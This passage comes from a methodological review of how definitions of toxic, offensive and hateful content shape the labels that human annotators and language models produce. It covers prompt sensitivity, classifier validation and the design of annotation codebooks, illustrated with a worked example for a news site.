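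Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model understood the definition, though. By the paper's count, 595 of the 3,480 comments were toxic (the majority votes give 803), so answering "no" every time would have scored 83%, more than any of the three models averaged. Falcon labelled 78% of the comments toxic without an explanation and 92% with one. When a model already answers "yes" that often, answering "yes" even more will lower its accuracy, whether or not it understands toxicity better.

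### Seventeen definitions of hate speech

A definition might help more if it contained the right elements. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects 20 definitions from research, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots, and breaks them down into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions mention a form of communication, a target, problematic content, and the characteristics for which the target is attacked. Some also include possible consequences, exceptions, a list of those characteristics, or a note that hate can be implicit.

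The researchers recombined these elements in fixed wording, so the definitions differed only in which elements they included. They tested 17 combinations with each of three small models on three sets of texts. HateCheck consists of short sentences written to test classifiers, Learning from the Worst contains deliberately difficult examples, and Measuring Hate Speech contains real comments. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over hateful and harmless texts.

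| Texts | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck | Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Mistral 7B | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5-XL | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
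| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3 8B | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral 7B | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5-XL | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

In five of the nine rows, the dataset's own definition produced a lower score than no definition. The last column favors the constructed definitions because it shows only the highest of 17 scores on the same texts, yet even that score is lower than the score with no definition in three rows. Only Flan-T5-XL consistently did better with a definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's training data included HateCheck, which would explain its high score without a definition.

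A dataset's own definition can lower a model's score in two ways. The model may misapply the definition, or it may apply it well while the original annotators used a different criterion. In the second case, the model loses points wherever the definition and the annotators' criterion lead to different labels. The scores alone don't show which of these happened.

Definitions had the clearest effects when they included a sentence about a particular kind of text. Without a definition, Mistral wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless HateCheck sentences that looked hateful. This fell to 23% when the definition said that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions don't count. The same exception seems to have made Mistral miss more of the hateful sentences, so part of the improvement may be because it answered "hateful" less often overall. No definition solved the problem of sentences that quote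 hate speech to condemn it. Llama 3 mislabelled 94% of the sentences that condemn hate speech, such as one calling anybody who says they hate gay people a bigot.

Melis and colleagues scored every definition against the same fixed labels, although a narrower definition should change some of the correct labels. Bulgarian law leaves gender and sexual orientation out of its protected characteristics, so an attack on gay people is not hate speech under that definition. To address this, Bunovska (2026) relabelled 3,634 test sentences for each of six definitions in a bachelor's thesis, *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*. Two definitions came from national laws, two from the rules of Meta and Reddit, and two from an academic framework.

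Bunovska then counted how often adding a definition corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right answer wrong. Legal and platform definitions generally guided the two small models better than academic definitions did, while broad and narrow definitions differed little. Counting these changes is a better test of whether a model follows instructions than measuring its agreement with old labels. The test would be worth repeating on stronger models, which may follow an unfamiliar definition more closely.

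### When only the wording or the format changes

To show that a definition affected a model's labels, researchers need to know how much rewording the prompt would have changed them anyway. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts meant to be equivalent and used them to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a location or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39% to 76%. On average, GPT-4o mini gave about 71% of the questions the same label under two different prompts. Liu didn't test harmful comments, but there is little reason to expect steadier results for them, since "offensive" is a much less clear category than "location".

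Liu reports far more stable results on a fact-checking task, but that stability depended on giving partial credit for near misses on a six-step scale. Without partial credit, pairs of prompts produced the same rating for only 46% to 71% of the statements.

Taking the majority vote of ten prompts raised agreement on the question types to about 95%. Some of that gain may come from overlap, because two random groups of ten drawn from 20 prompts share five on average. Liu also warns that voting can make a wrong answer more consistent.

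Some of the variation in models' labels comes from the texts themselves. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), each model received 64 prompts. For most models, labels varied more from prompt to prompt on texts that had also divided human annotators, by up to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 0.5. Varying the prompt could therefore help identify doubtful comments.

Reiter and colleagues tested how task format affects the labelling of offensive language and hate speech when the definitions stay the same. They used the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment with screen layouts. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, labelled every tweet three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied in whether the model answered both questions separately or together (and in which order), whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to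 state its confidence.

Across the 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 when a model repeated the same task, 0.76 between two designs, and 0.54 between a model and the human majority. A researcher who only repeated one design would have found the labels very reliable, without seeing how they changed between designs.

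The next table shows how this affects the 95% margin of error on the share of tweets with each label. Each row adds a source of variation to those above it.

| Variation included | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Repeated runs | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Task design | ±11.1 points | ±11.4 points |
| Choice of model | ±12.8 points | ±17.7 points |

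Llama 3.1 8B probably inflates the figures in the last two rows. Its labels were erratic even when it repeated the same task, and giving it six tweets at a time lowered its share of offensive labels by 20 points, compared with at most 6 for any other model. Excluding it hardly changes the two medians.

People and models also responded differently to being asked both questions together. The share of tweets that people called offensive fell by 6.0 points, while the models' share rose by an average of 2.7 points when the question about offensiveness came first. Most of that rise came from a few models. GPT-4o mini's share rose by 6.8 points and GPT-5.4's by only 0.2. An instruction that works on crowdworkers may therefore not work on a model, and two models may react differently to it.

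The models labelled about 79% of the tweets offensive, while people labelled between 52% and 59% offensive, depending on the layout. For hate speech, both averaged around 30%. Swearing may explain part of the gap in offensive labels, but this is a guess, because Reiter and colleagues didn't analyse which features of the tweets the models responded to. In one prompt they print, the sample tweet is a cheerful boast about a new apartment and uses the word "bitch", and the sample answer is "offensive, not hateful".

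Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence can't replace testing several designs. In their appendix, however, when a tweet whose label changed between designs was compared with one whose label didn't, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first in roughly 93% of pairs. Low confidence can therefore flag unstable labels, at least in that model, but it doesn't show which way the overall share would move under another design. High confidence was a poor guide to whether people would agree.

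The standard deviation across designs was between 5 and 6 points for both labels. As with the layouts for people, the effect of a new definition can be compared with this variation.

### How a substitute feature gets into a classifier

During training, a classifier takes in a comment, produces a probability that the label is "toxic", and adjusts its internal weights to bring that probability closer to the label people gave. If training goes as well as it can, the score for a comment with detectable features $x$ will be

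$$\hat{p}(x) = P(\text{label} = \text{toxic} \mid x)$$

The score thus estimates how often annotators apply the label to comments like this one, even if the definition refers to how likely readers are to leave. If annotators took threats as a sign that readers would want to leave, comments with threats will score high whether or not readers actually leave.

Majority voting and a cut-off can turn annotators' slight preference into a rule. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling a sarcastic comment toxic. A majority of five will do so about 68% of the time. If sarcasm is the only useful feature the classifier detects, it will score every sarcastic comment 0.68 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, label them all toxic. If each annotator's chance is 40%, the majority will call 32% of sarcastic comments toxic, and the classifier will label none of them toxic. Two groups of annotators who differ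 by 20 points could therefore produce classifiers that give opposite labels to every sarcastic comment.

Real classifiers use many features at once, so the effect is rarely this stark. They can also learn substitutes of their own. If most of the threats in the training data contain swearing, the classifier may rely heavily on swearwords. It would then miss a politely worded threat that every annotator would have caught.

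Researchers usually test a classifier on labelled comments they set aside from training, but this won't reveal either problem because the same annotators labelled those comments with the same habits. For example, a classifier that has learned to spot threats will do well on test labels that also depend on threats.

### Checking a classifier against its definition

One way around this is to compare the classifier's scores with what the definition predicts. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues do so for Perspective, which more than 750 publications had used or discussed by July 2024. They cite *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), in which Saveski, Roy and Roy found that toxic conversations had larger reply trees. They infer that the definition's phrase about people leaving a discussion had little influence on what Perspective detects.

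The inference is plausible, but the Twitter evidence is weaker than it looks. A long conversation has more chances to turn toxic, so size may lead to toxicity rather than the reverse. Saveski, Roy and Roy also found that people in toxic conversations were less likely to follow one another, so strangers could have kept arriving while some original participants left. A better test would compare how often people stop posting after a reply with a high toxicity score and after a similar reply with a low one.

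Researchers can run new tests of Perspective only until it shuts down at the end of 2026. After that, they will have only the scores they have saved, and won't be able to alter one feature of a comment to see how its score changes.

*DefVerify* (2024) proposes a more general way to check whether a hate speech classifier reflects its dataset's definition. It breaks the definition into components, such as which groups are protected, whether attacks on dominant groups count, and whether the text has to incite something. It also records these components for each sentence in HateCheck and adds further sentences that are offensive. The components show which sentences a classifier should flag under a given definition. For example, if the definition covers attacks on men, a classifier that ignores such attacks doesn't reflect the definition.

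The researchers tried this on classifiers trained on six widely used datasets. For most of the datasets, the classifier failed to recognise aspects of hate speech that the definition explicitly mentions. The annotators may have ignored those aspects, the dataset may contain too few examples of them, or the training may have failed. Each fault needs a different fix, but a failed test sentence doesn't show which one occurred.

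### Judging a ready-made model

People who reuse a classifier often have only its documentation to go on. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues wrote a decision tree for them, with eight questions:

1. Does the definition name comment features? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 4.
2. Does the definition match the concept you want to study? If so, go to question 6. If not, go to question 3.
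3. Does it match in part? If so, go to question 4. If not, find another model.
4. Can you adjust the model to fit your concept? If so, go to question 6. If not, go to question 5.
5. Is your concept mainly about insults or name-calling? If so, go to question 6. If not, find another model.
6. Did the annotators receive the definition? If so, go to question 7. If not, find another model.
7. Does the definition contain nested terms that people could interpret in many ways? If not, you can use the model. If so, go to question 8.
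8. Did the annotators get guidance on those terms, or is there evidence of how they interpreted them? If so, the model may be suitable. If not, find another.

For question 1, the researchers suggest marking up the definition with their codebook, as they do with a published definition of impoliteness. "Weirdo" and "traitor" are examples of name-calling, which an annotator can check. "Vulgarity" and "words that indicated non-cooperation" are nested terms that would need their own definitions.

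Question 4 is less demanding than it sounds, because Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Users can't change how it combines features into a toxicity score, but they can build their own measure from the separate scores, for example by training a new model that weights them differently. After the shutdown, this will work only with scores that somebody has already collected.

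All three classifiers that the paper discusses fail the tree if it is followed strictly. Davidson and colleagues' classifier for offensive language fails question 6 because their annotators received no definition of "offensive". A hate speech classifier that Aluru and colleagues trained on several datasets with conflicting definitions in effect fails the same question. Perspective reaches question 8 but fails it unless someone can show how annotators understood "leave a discussion".

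The tree also conflicts with the advice that goes with it. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues say that any of the three classifiers may suit somebody who mainly wants to find insults and name-calling. But question 5 leads that person to question 6, which rules out two of the three. The advice seems more sensible here. If annotators reliably label insults as offensive, a classifier trained on their labels may be good at finding insults even though nobody defined "offensive".

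A larger weakness is that every question is about the documents behind a model, and none is about what the model does. The study has the same limitation. It analysed crowdworkers' labels as a simulation of the data behind the three classifiers, so the traits it found are predictions about what such classifiers detect. The study also says that the tree still needs testing with the people who would use it.

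Anyone who can run the classifier can add the missing test without recruiting annotators. They could score edited pairs, such as the plain and sarcastic comments about the mayor's plan, and compare the results. Most classifiers give the same text the same score each time, so a few dozen pairs for each feature would show roughly how much that feature affects the score. For a prompted language model, they would have to repeat the comparison with several prompt wordings and formats.

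## How can a harm definition be written so that annotators label what is meant?

Annotators who receive an incomplete definition fill in the gaps themselves. Several projects have tried to prevent this by writing down the decisions annotators would otherwise make alone. Detailed rules can make annotators agree more, but they take much longer to apply, and some long sets of rules have helped little. It is also harder to tell whether the rules still cover the harm they were meant to identify.

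### Five choices behind a definition of hate speech

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, don't offer a definition of their own, because a social network and a court need different ones. They list five choices that anyone writing a definition should make deliberately:

1. Which groups count as targets?
2. Do attacks on a society's dominant group count, and on the same terms?
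3. Does it matter who is speaking, for example a politician or a member of the targeted group?
4. What in the text has to connect the abuse to the group: a slur, a stereotype, or a mention of the group or its characteristics?
5. What might the text lead to: violence, hatred, discrimination, or only insult?

They insist that every definition require a connection to the group. In their view, "They should lock you up!" is threatening but isn't hate speech unless something in the text, such as a slur, links it to the target's group. An annotator can check for such a link without guessing anyone's feelings.

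Khurana and colleagues also looked at how 20 English datasets handled these choices. Eighteen named their target groups, but only six specified what kind of reference to the group the text must contain, and none mentioned the speaker. Only five made clear whether attacks on dominant groups count, so annotators for the other 15 had no guidance on whether an insult to white people or men counts.

Khurana and colleagues turn the choices into instructions by writing a series of yes-or-no questions. In one example, based on Dutch criminal law, the annotator checks whether the target belongs to a listed group, whether the text refers explicitly to that group, and whether it insults the group or incites violence, hatred or discrimination. A "no" ends the process. Insults based on gender don't count, because the law doesn't include gender when it covers insults. The researchers call this omission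 debatable, but readers can see it in the instructions. The answers also show why an annotator rejected a text, for example because the group wasn't on the list or because the insult seemed too mild.

Khurana and colleagues offer these questions as illustrations and didn't test them on annotators. Some terms in the questions are themselves open to interpretation. "Incite violence" could cover both "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!", and the researchers recommend discussing examples of different severity with annotators. The questions also apply only to texts that contain "abuse", which somebody has to identify first.

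### A rule with two parts

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, tested a definition of "toxic" that works like a formula:

$$\text{toxic}(x) \iff D(x) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ A(x) \geq 1$$

$D$ is 1 if the text explicitly targets other people and 0 otherwise. $A$ is 0 for no aggression, 1 for mild aggression and 2 for intense aggression. Annotators work out $A$ by adding up points:

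- Each kind of aggressive item, such as an insulting noun or adjective, counts 1 point.
- Each kind of "catalyst", such as a command, a rhetorical question or irony, counts half a point.
- Repeating the same kind of item adds nothing.
- Without any aggressive item, the score is 0, however many catalysts there are.
- A score above 0 and up to 1 is mild, and anything higher is intense.

Under a special rule, false claims about people count as an aggressive item worth half a point if a catalyst accompanies them. "Shut the door" scores 0 because a command is only a catalyst. "Shut up, you idiot" scores 1.5 and addresses someone, so it is toxic. Swearing about one's own bad luck is aggressive but not toxic.

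Two students labelled 400 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets with no criteria, and two others labelled the same tweets with the formula.

| What they labelled | Annotators | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no criteria | A marketing student and a linguistics student | 76.5% | 0.52 |
| Toxicity, with criteria | Two linguistics students | 92.5% | 0.75 |
| Direction ($D$) | The same two | 91.5% | 0.59 |
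| Aggression ($A$) | The same two | 90.8% | 0.84 |

This is weak evidence because each group had only two people. Any two students might happen to think alike, and the pair with criteria also had more similar backgrounds, five hours of training and a group discussion. Working with the criteria also took longer, at 12 to 13 hours per person including training, compared with 4 to 4.5 hours without them.

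The criteria also changed how many tweets the annotators labelled toxic. A calculation from the kappas and agreement rates for all pairs of annotators suggests that the two without criteria called about 54% and 67% of the tweets toxic, and the two with criteria about 81% and 82%. The increase is surprising because Hou wanted to stop annotators from mislabelling casual speech and African American English as offensive. The point system may be responsible, since one of the trained annotators remarked that a phrase counted if some people saw it as aggressive, regardless of how the writer had used it. The test of whether a tweet was aimed at somebody was supposed to exclude harmless uses, but by the same calculation the annotators judged that nearly nine in ten tweets were.

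### One question for each trait

A project can also ask annotators about insults, threats and sarcasm separately and decide later which of them make a comment toxic. *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task* (Risch, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to detect toxic and other kinds of comments. Four trained annotators labelled 3,244 comments from the Facebook page of a German news programme. According to *ur-iw-hnt at GermEval 2021* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, agreement between annotators (alpha) was between 0.73 and 0.89 for insults, vulgar language and sarcasm, and between 0.83 and 0.90 for discrimination, attempts to discredit people, accusations of lying and threats of violence.

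Those figures are far higher than the alpha of 0.34 that Price and colleagues got for sarcasm from crowdworkers. The comments, the language and the number of annotators also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap. But the German figures show that people can learn to recognise sarcasm consistently. *Data Science Kitchen at GermEval 2021* (2021) describes the toxic category as including "ruthless cynism", which annotators would find very hard to apply without more specific questions.

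*It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022) used six labels for 40,136 tweets about immigration. Four are forms of incivility (rudeness): profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination. The other two, discrimination and hostility, are forms of intolerance, which threatens people's rights or equality. About 18,000 tweets had at least one label, and these averaged nearly two labels each. Annotators labelled a tweet swearing at the American immigration agency ICE as both profanity and an insult. A single "offensive" label would have put it in the same category as a call to deport an ethnic group.

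The annotators were ten students, who trained until their alpha reached 0.68 for two weeks in a row. They then met to discuss every disagreement until they agreed on the labels. Bianchi and colleagues criticise projects that choose their methods to save time or maximise agreement, and their own method is more careful than a majority vote. But it takes longer, and some discussions ended with a label that nobody had chosen at first. The researchers acknowledge that they can't easily document the reasoning, so part of what the labels mean was decided in meetings and isn't in the codebook.

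"Hostility" combines several original labels, including dehumanisation and serious threats, because each had too few tweets to train a classifier. Bianchi and colleagues accept that annotators might have labelled differently if asked about "hostility" directly.

Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, reduced the scheme to two questions, one about tone and one about content, and applied it to 2,030 memes:

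| | Tolerant content | Intolerant content |
|---|---|---|
| Civil tone | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil tone | 13% | 31% |

Tone and content usually went together, but about one in six intolerant memes had a civil tone. Hou's formula, which requires aggression, could miss such attacks. The memes' original "hateful" label largely missed incivility and political intolerance.

Two experts reached a kappa of 0.77 for tone and 0.78 for content, but their kappas with a trained non-expert were only 0.37 to 0.42, so the guidelines evidently didn't contain everything the experts knew. The experts had also discussed their interpretations and relabelled the memes they disagreed on. If the published kappas include that second round, they overstate how well the experts would agree on new memes.

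### Comparing comments instead of classifying them

Annotators can sometimes say which of two comments is worse even if they don't know where "offensive" begins. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used such comparisons to score 6,000 Reddit comments for offensiveness. Crowdworkers saw four comments at a time and picked the most and the least offensive, a method called best–worst scaling. If someone picks A as the most offensive of comments A, B, C and D, and D as the least, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, all except B against C.

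Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, which gave 48 judgements per comment. Its score, which can run from −1 to 1, is the share of those judgements in which people picked it as the most offensive minus the share in which they picked it as the least. A comment picked as the most offensive 24 times and the least offensive 6 times would score 0.50 − 0.125, or about 0.38.

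To check reliability, Hada and colleagues repeatedly split the judgements of each set into two halves and found that scores calculated from each half correlated at 0.88. This isn't comparable with an alpha of 0.88, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. By the standard formula for averages, scores based on one judgement each would correlate at about 0.23. Both halves also used the same sets of four, so a comment that happened to appear beside very nasty ones would get a low score in both.

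Annotators who compare comments don't need to agree on a cut-off, but they still need to know what to compare. Hada and colleagues gave annotators a deliberately broad definition, including name-calling, anger and "hurtful sarcasm", and encouraged them to follow their instincts. If every annotator overrated swearing, the ranking would still be consistent. The annotators don't seem to have gone by swearwords alone, since some comments with phrases such as "Hell yes" scored low. A website that wants to remove offensive comments would still have to choose a cut-off, though it could do so after seeing which comments fall on either side.

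### Two larger projects

Annotators can still disagree when a definition merges existing ones, even though merging seems to leave nothing out. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) combined earlier definitions of toxicity into hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. Six students labelled about 11,500 texts using eight criteria, each with an example. After three rounds of training, their agreement (alpha) was 0.56. This was higher than in two of the three earlier projects the paper cites (0.46, 0.51 and 0.64), but by the usual convention it is too low for even tentative conclusions.

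Contradictions in the instructions may have lowered agreement between annotators. The paper points out that swearing isn't always toxic, as when someone swears while calling a person beautiful. But the codebook lists profanity as an example of abusive language, and abusive language makes a text toxic. Annotators also had to imagine themselves in the targeted group and label a text non-toxic if an innocent reading came easily to mind. For an ambiguous joke about immigrants, those two instructions could lead to opposite labels. Some definitions are also circular, such as the codebook's definition of hate speech as "offensive and discriminatory discourse".

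In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used Twitter's own policy instead of choosing among definitions. They were measuring how well Twitter had enforced that policy, so it was the right standard whether or not they agreed with it. Annotators put each tweet in one of three categories. Hate attacks a protected group or promotes violence against it, offensive content is abusive or profane without targeting such a group, and everything else is neutral. Two annotators then decided whether each hateful tweet was violent, for example because it called for physical harm.

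The project employed 36 trained native speakers, with three labelling each of 540,000 tweets. Kappa was only 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Annotators probably disagreed more about the line between offensive and neutral than about hate, because only 0.29% of ordinary tweets were hateful. The first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. This review makes the final labels more consistent than the kappa suggests, but also dependent on one person's reading of the policy, and it can't recover hateful tweets that all three annotators missed.

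### Rewriting the definition of "toxic"

The crowdworkers who labelled political comments saw "toxic" defined as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make readers want to leave. How to improve this definition depends on what the labels are for. Suppose a news site wants its moderators to review comments that attack people. The examples and pilot results below are invented.

**Replace the nested terms.** The site goes through the phrases one by one and notes what each replacement loses.

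| Original phrase | Replacement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "rude, disrespectful" | Insults, name-calling and slurs aimed at people | Coldness and condescension |
| "unreasonable" | Nothing | Bad arguments and false claims |
| "likely to make readers want to leave" | Threats, wishes of harm, and telling someone to leave or shut up | Anything else that drives readers away |

The last replacement is a decision about what to look for, and it doesn't show why readers leave. If the site wants to know why they leave, it should measure people's behaviour.

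**Turn the features into questions.** The annotator answers each one separately. Does the writer of this comment

1. call a person or group of people an insulting name, or use a slur for them?
2. describe them as stupid, worthless, disgusting or less than human, in any words?
3. threaten them or wish them physical harm?
4. tell them to shut up or leave the discussion?

One "yes" is enough, which also settles whether the original definition meant "and" or "or". The site should probably call the result "personal attack", because annotators may have their own ideas of what "toxic" means.

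**A definition should include borderline cases.** Quotation needs a rule because it is hard for both annotators and classifiers. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers often mistook tweets that quoted or mentioned hate for hateful ones. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of comments on the Chinese platform Weibo, offers a useful model. Its codebook counts a comment as toxic only if the commenter "personally uses" an insult, threat or similar expression, and it excludes civil criticism and reports of other people's abuse. For the news site, "He called me an idiot" would be a "no", and "He called you an idiot, and he was right" would be a "yes".

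Annotators could restate what a sarcastic writer means in plain words before answering the questions. "Oh sure, the mayor's plan will fix the buses" means that the plan won't work, so the answer is "no". "Only a genius like our mayor could lose a bus" means that the mayor is stupid, so the answer is "yes". *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) similarly counts ironic agreement as disagreement. Restating the comment brings back some guessing about intention, but only about what the sentence means, not whether the writer wanted to hurt anyone.

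The site also has to decide whether to count insults to people whom most readers despise. It might count an insult to a Nazi so that all users follow the same rules, though another site could reasonably decide otherwise. If a comment makes no sense without the rest of the thread, annotators should choose "can't tell". The instructions should include examples of such comments, because Welbl and colleagues' annotators hardly ever used such an option.

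Piloting the questions can show where annotators need clearer criteria. *Counter with Evidence!*, a 2026 project on replies to hate speech, began with a pilot of 500 texts. Its annotators disagreed substantially at first, and their discussions of contested cases produced criteria and decision rules for the main round. It also helps to sort disagreements by cause before changing anything. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a dataset of toxic comments in context, separates annotation errors from other causes of disagreement for part of its data and doesn't treat every disagreement as a problem.

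Suppose two annotators label 200 comments for the news site and disagree on 30:

| Cause | Comments | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator made a slip | 10 | Correct the label and leave the rules alone |
| They understood sarcasm differently | 8 | Add an example on each side of the line |
| They disagreed on whether a political party is a "group of people" | 7 | Add a rule |
| They needed the rest of the thread | 5 | Show the comment being answered |

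The new rule might count attacks on a party's voters but not on the party itself.

A revised definition needs to be tested again on new comments, because annotators will remember what they decided about the old ones. Ideally, the test should also include new annotators. If only people who attended the discussions can apply the rules, some of the rules have not been written down. Once the wording is stable, a crossed test against the old definition would show whether the new one changed what annotators look for.

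### Can annotators agree on the wrong thing?

The most serious objection to checkable definitions is that they may raise agreement by leaving out whatever is hard to check. In Hou's formula, for example, irony counts only as a catalyst, so a sarcastic comment without an aggressive item scores 0 for aggression. Annotators also mark implicit attacks, which are often ironic, as not directed at others. Many cutting remarks therefore can't be labelled toxic, however consistently annotators apply the rules. Atil and colleagues openly exclude some microaggressions because recognising them would require knowing the audience or context.

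A vague definition can produce better labels than a clear one that leaves out some kinds of harm. Suppose 30 of 100 comments are harmful, and 6 of the 30 are sarcastic. If annotators apply a codebook that leaves out sarcasm and make no mistakes in applying it, they find 24 harmful comments and have a kappa of 1. Suppose other annotators use a vague definition, and each has a 75% chance of recognising a harmful comment and a 10% chance of flagging a harmless one. Their kappa is only about 0.43, but a majority of five would find about 27 of the harmful comments and wrongly flag fewer than one harmless comment on average.

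The vague definition does better here only because the annotators make independent mistakes. If they all overlook sarcasm, the majority will find about 22 of the 30, fewer than with the codebook. Annotators given a vague definition seem to share some default assumptions, so taking a majority vote won't always remove their mistakes.

The best reply to the objection is that a vague definition also leaves things out, but nobody can see what. Someone who reads Hou's rules can notice the problem with irony and change the rules, but nobody can tell from "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" whether the annotators counted irony. This is a strong argument for writing the rules down, but only if somebody then looks for what they miss.

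The news site could add a fifth question asking whether the comment attacks someone in a way the other questions don't cover, and if so, how. It would keep these answers out of the label until it had written a rule for them. It could also show a sample of unmarked comments to people who haven't seen the codebook and ask which they find harmful. Khurana and colleagues recommend including members of the targeted groups as annotators because they are more likely to notice subtle attacks, which is also a reason to include them in this check. If the reviewers keep picking condescending comments, the site has to decide whether it meant to include condescension.

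### When to leave the terms open

If researchers want to know what people find harmful, a strict definition is unsuitable, because annotators told that only insults and threats count can't reveal that they also mind condescension. Röttger and colleagues' descriptive approach suits this aim better.

A definition can leave one term open and still specify others. In another of Khurana and colleagues' examples, the aim is to learn which groups people see as possible victims of hate speech. Annotators say whether the abuse is aimed at a specific group but receive no list of groups. The questions about explicit references and incitement stay the same. Disagreement about the group is then a finding, although annotators will still disagree somewhat about what counts as incitement.

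A project can also collect both kinds of answer by first asking whether people find a comment harmful, without defining the word, and then asking about specific harms such as insults and threats. Annotators have to answer the open question for the whole batch of comments before they see the specific questions, because otherwise they will have those questions in mind from the second comment on. When revising the codebook, the project can then read the comments that many people found harmful but that got no "yes" on the specific questions.
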